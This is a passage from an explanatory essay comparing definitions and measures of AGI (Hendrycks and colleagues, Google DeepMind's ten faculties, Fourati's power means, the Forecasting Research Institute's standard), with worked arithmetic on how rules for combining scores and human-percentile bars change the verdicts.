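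*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, commends this one for specifying its comparison group precisely and measuring against population norms. That is generous, because although the phrase is precise, Hendrycks and colleagues report scores for two models and none for a real adult. They explain that 100 stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not for someone with a degree. If an ordinary graduate scored 75, for example, GPT-5 would be much closer to ordinary graduates than its score of 57 suggests.

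The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition is a list of tasks that people assess by hand, so others can grade newer models, but two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure both sides. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that draw on several of the others, problem solving and social cognition.

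Researchers would test a system on many tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The researchers would then work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each ability.

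The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it must have finished upper-secondary school or the equivalent. Burnell and colleagues want it to cover the full range of human ability, but also to include the knowledge that people usually get from schooling. Most people in any broad sample of adults lack specialist knowledge, so a machine can easily outrank them on it. Burnell and colleagues' list includes legal knowledge, so a model that Levels of AGI would place below a typical lawyer could rank near the top of this sample.

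They describe three possible results:

| Place in the sample | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Below the median on at least one faculty | Significant weaknesses, and probably trouble with some real-world work |
| Above the median on all ten | The system would probably do well in many real-world settings |
| At the 99th percentile on all ten | The system can match almost anyone in the sample |

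They considered requiring a system to match the best person in every ability, but a sample's maximum is hard to estimate because it depends on one person's performance on one day.

All three systems are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues report no results for real models. They say good tests were still largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also ask testers to report how uncertain each placement is, because a model can give very different answers to the same task on different tries and a test of "attention" may measure something else.

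### One profile, several verdicts

Combining a system's percentiles on ten abilities into one overall judgment requires a rule. Such a rule is needed, for example, to compare a system at the 99th percentile on eight abilities and the 20th on the other two with a system at the 80th on all ten.

| Rule | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99 | 80 |
| Mean of the standard scores, converted to a percentile | 95 | 80 |
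| Mean of the percentiles | 83 | 80 |
| Minimum | 20 | 80 |

The mean of the percentiles is (8 × 99 + 2 × 20)/10 = 83.2. The median is 99, and would still be 99 if the system scored zero on the two weak faculties. The minimum is 20, which doesn't reflect the eight strong ones. Averaging in standard deviations gives a higher result than averaging percentiles, because percentiles compress differences at the top of the scale. The 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the average person and the 20th is 0.84 below, so the mean is 1.69 above, or about the 95th percentile.

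The same choice moves the jagged system between Levels of AGI, because Morris and colleagues hesitate over what share of tasks counts as "most". If we treat each faculty as one task and "most" means eight out of ten, the system is Exceptional, level 4. If "most" means nine out of ten, it drops to Emerging, level 1, because it is below the median of skilled adults on its two weak faculties.

Hendrycks and colleagues use two rules. Their published total is a mean, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. But they call a system AGI only if it scores 100, which requires full marks on every ability, so that judgment depends on the system's weakest ability. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, which fits the AGI rule better than it fits the mean.

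Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, attacks the mean for this reason and recalculates the scores with a family of averages,

*M*_p = ((*s*₁^p + *s*₂^p + … + *s*_n^p)/*n*)^(1/p),

where the *s* values are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. Lowering *p* gives more weight to the weakest scores. Near 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls without limit, it approaches the minimum.

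| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati, who starts from 58 for GPT-5 rather than 57, recommends the last row as a compromise. GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, and Fourati points out that this is closer to 24 than to 58. That is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not comparable with a percentage of a human profile.

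The 16 also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and GPT-5 has a zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor. A floor of one-millionth of full marks reproduces the 16, while a floor of one-hundredth would give 39. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell those two floors apart, so the result mostly reflects the choice of floor.

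*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes a system's worst result in each family as its score there, and awards a level only to systems that pass a threshold in every family. This kind of rule suits a pilot's medical exam, where excellent hearing doesn't make up for blindness. It is a poor way to track progress, because a system could improve enormously at nine out of ten abilities and stay at the same level if the tenth remained below the threshold.

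### Above the median on everything

Being above the median on all ten faculties is much rarer among people than it sounds, so a system that manages it is not like an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median on each, and a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being above it on all ten.

Human abilities do go together, with an average correlation of about 0.5 between mental tests. If every pair of the ten abilities has exactly that correlation, and scores follow normal curves, the answer is 1 in 11. To see why, write a person's standard score on ability *i* as

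*z*_i = (*g* + *e*_i)/√2,

where *g* is a part that all ten abilities share and *e*_i is a part peculiar to ability *i*. The eleven parts (one *g* and ten *e*s) are independent draws from the same normal curve. Any two abilities have only *g* in common, and *g* supplies half the variance of each, which makes their correlation 0.5.

The person is above the median on ability *i* when *g* + *e*_i > 0, which means *e*_i > −*g*. She is above it on all ten when −*g* is smaller than every *e*. Since the curve is symmetric, −*g* is another draw from it. The eleven numbers are therefore interchangeable and equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −*g* is the smallest is 1/11.

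Higher bars thin out the crowd quickly:

| Bar on all ten abilities | People who clear it, if abilities are unrelated | If every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

By the same calculation, only 1 person in 11 is below the median on all ten abilities. A system exactly at the median on all ten therefore equals or beats only about 9 per cent of people on every ability, and the other 91 per cent are better than it at something. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each ability taken separately, but a system only just above the median doesn't match half the people on all ten. Their statement about the 99th percentile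 is more accurate. At a correlation of 0.5, a system at that level would equal or beat about 93 per cent of people on every ability.

The standard of a well-educated adult has the same difficulty. For full marks on general knowledge alone, this adult needs the top exam grade in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, or equivalent knowledge, as well as a grip on current affairs and popular music. She must also do calculus, write well, proofread a long document and tell which of two notes is higher. Plenty of educated people can do most of this, but someone who can do all of it to the required standard on the same day must be uncommon, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how uncommon.

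The essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to this sort of standard because people present AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it distant when current models miss a threshold that almost no human meets either. The objection is correct about the word "human-level". A definition that most people fail may still be useful, but it needs a different name.

### A person or a whole workforce

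The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, uses a much higher standard. Its panel definition of AGI requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human comes close to this, because someone who is better than nine in ten tax lawyers has not had time to also become better than nine in ten radiologists.

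This puts it at one end of a range of definitions:

| Definition | People in the comparison | How well | On how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Adults with the skill | 50th percentile | Most cognitive tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues, middle profile | Adults who finished upper-secondary school | Above the median | All ten faculties |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Set pass marks | All ten abilities |
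| Mollick, in One Useful Thing | Human experts | As good as most | Most intellectual tasks on a computer |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals in each occupation | Above the 90th percentile | Every mainly non-physical occupation |

The jagged system from the last example beats most people on eight tasks out of ten, so it would satisfy Mollick's definition taken literally. Mollick doesn't read it that way, which is why he calls Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI. In practice, people notice the exceptions even though "most" allows for them.

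Requiring a system to clear the bar in every occupation also creates a measurement problem. Suppose a system does clear the bar in all of 200 occupations, and each test gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing all 200 tests is only about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). A forecaster who expects AGI by this definition to come late may partly be expecting someone to find one occupation where the system still falls short.

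To judge whether AI could do all the office work in an economy, we need to compare it with a workforce rather than a single person. One model can run as many copies as its owner will pay for, and each copy can do a different job, so it makes sense to ask about every office job. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave this question out. They say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI or a superhuman aggregate of everybody's expertise.

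Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, discusses a version between these two, in which employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. He thinks that this clearly hadn't happened by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and only lacks the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the software yet, the AGI doesn't exist yet either. The word "almost" is useful because a system can still qualify if employers prefer people for a single occupation.

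### A profile or a single number

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total. Their example is a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero on storing memories, which they compare to a person with amnesia. An employer who saw only the total would not know that the system could not remember the previous day's work.

Prunty and colleagues argue more broadly that predictable failure is more useful to an organisation than a high average. If we know only that a high jumper has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts, we can't say whether she will clear the next bar, because we don't know how high the others were. But we can predict that she will fail at three metres if we know that she can clear two. Managers can use a weaker system that always fails at the same kind of task more easily than a stronger one that fails at random, because they know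 which work to keep for people.

The main argument for a single number is that somebody eventually has to decide. A company either buys the system or doesn't, and a regulator who wants a rule to start at some level of ability has to specify that level. A profile only postpones this choice. Prunty and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They asked 410 employees how much each ability matters in their work and used the answers to weight each AI system's profile into a suitability score. They acknowledge that the score reflects how important an ability is but doesn't check whether the system has enough of it to do the task. A strong ability can therefore still hide a weakness that makes the system unfit for the task, which is the fault they found with averages.

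Profiles also contain averages. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for visual processing, which looks like a moderate weakness, combines 2 out of 4 for perceiving images, 2 out of 3 for generating them, and zero for both visual reasoning and scanning a complex scene. Finding a route through a maze requires scanning, but the ten-part profile doesn't show GPT-5's zero for it.

The rule for combining scores across abilities should depend on the decision it will inform. If a job needs four of ten abilities, the relevant figure is the lowest of those four scores, and the other six don't matter. For comparing two general assistants that will get many kinds of small requests, a mean weighted by the mix of requests is fine. A single number for "how close to human" a system is isn't tied to any decision, so there is no basis for choosing one rule over another.

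### Whether people belong in the frame at all

Hendrycks and colleagues justify using people as the reference by saying that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Some other animals may have it too, but humans are a fair starting point for the range of things people want machines to do. A century of research on human abilities also provides a ready-made list, so AI companies don't each have to write their own, which might favor their products.

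That list may still be the wrong one for machines. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some human faculties don't matter for AI, and that AI systems will develop abilities that people lack. Some already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Language models also receive text directly, while people read it with their eyes. Burnell and colleagues regard receiving text directly as an easier version of reading, and ask only that a system understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

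Prunty and colleagues object more to the tests than to the list of abilities. Tests made for people are usually short, and language models have probably seen them, or close copies, in training. The researchers say experts could make tests that are valid for both people and machines, but this takes more careful work than a company can do each time it wants to assess a new model. Google DeepMind's private tests would keep models from seeing the questions in training, as long as the tests stay private.

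A deeper disagreement is over how far a machine may use its own methods. Hendrycks and colleagues call some common techniques "contortions" that hide a missing ability. One is pasting a whole project into a model's prompt because it can't remember the project from last week. Another is letting it search the web because its recall is unreliable. They turn off search for the commonsense questions but allow it for questions about current affairs.

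Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they don't care how it keeps track of information as long as it does. They admit that this has awkward results, because a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look things up. They would give the people in the sample the same tools. Under their rules, a model that saves notes on each conversation and consults them the next day could rank respectably on memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues might see another contortion. Most office workers would side with DeepMind, since they don't mind if a colleague remembers yesterday's meeting only because she wrote it down.
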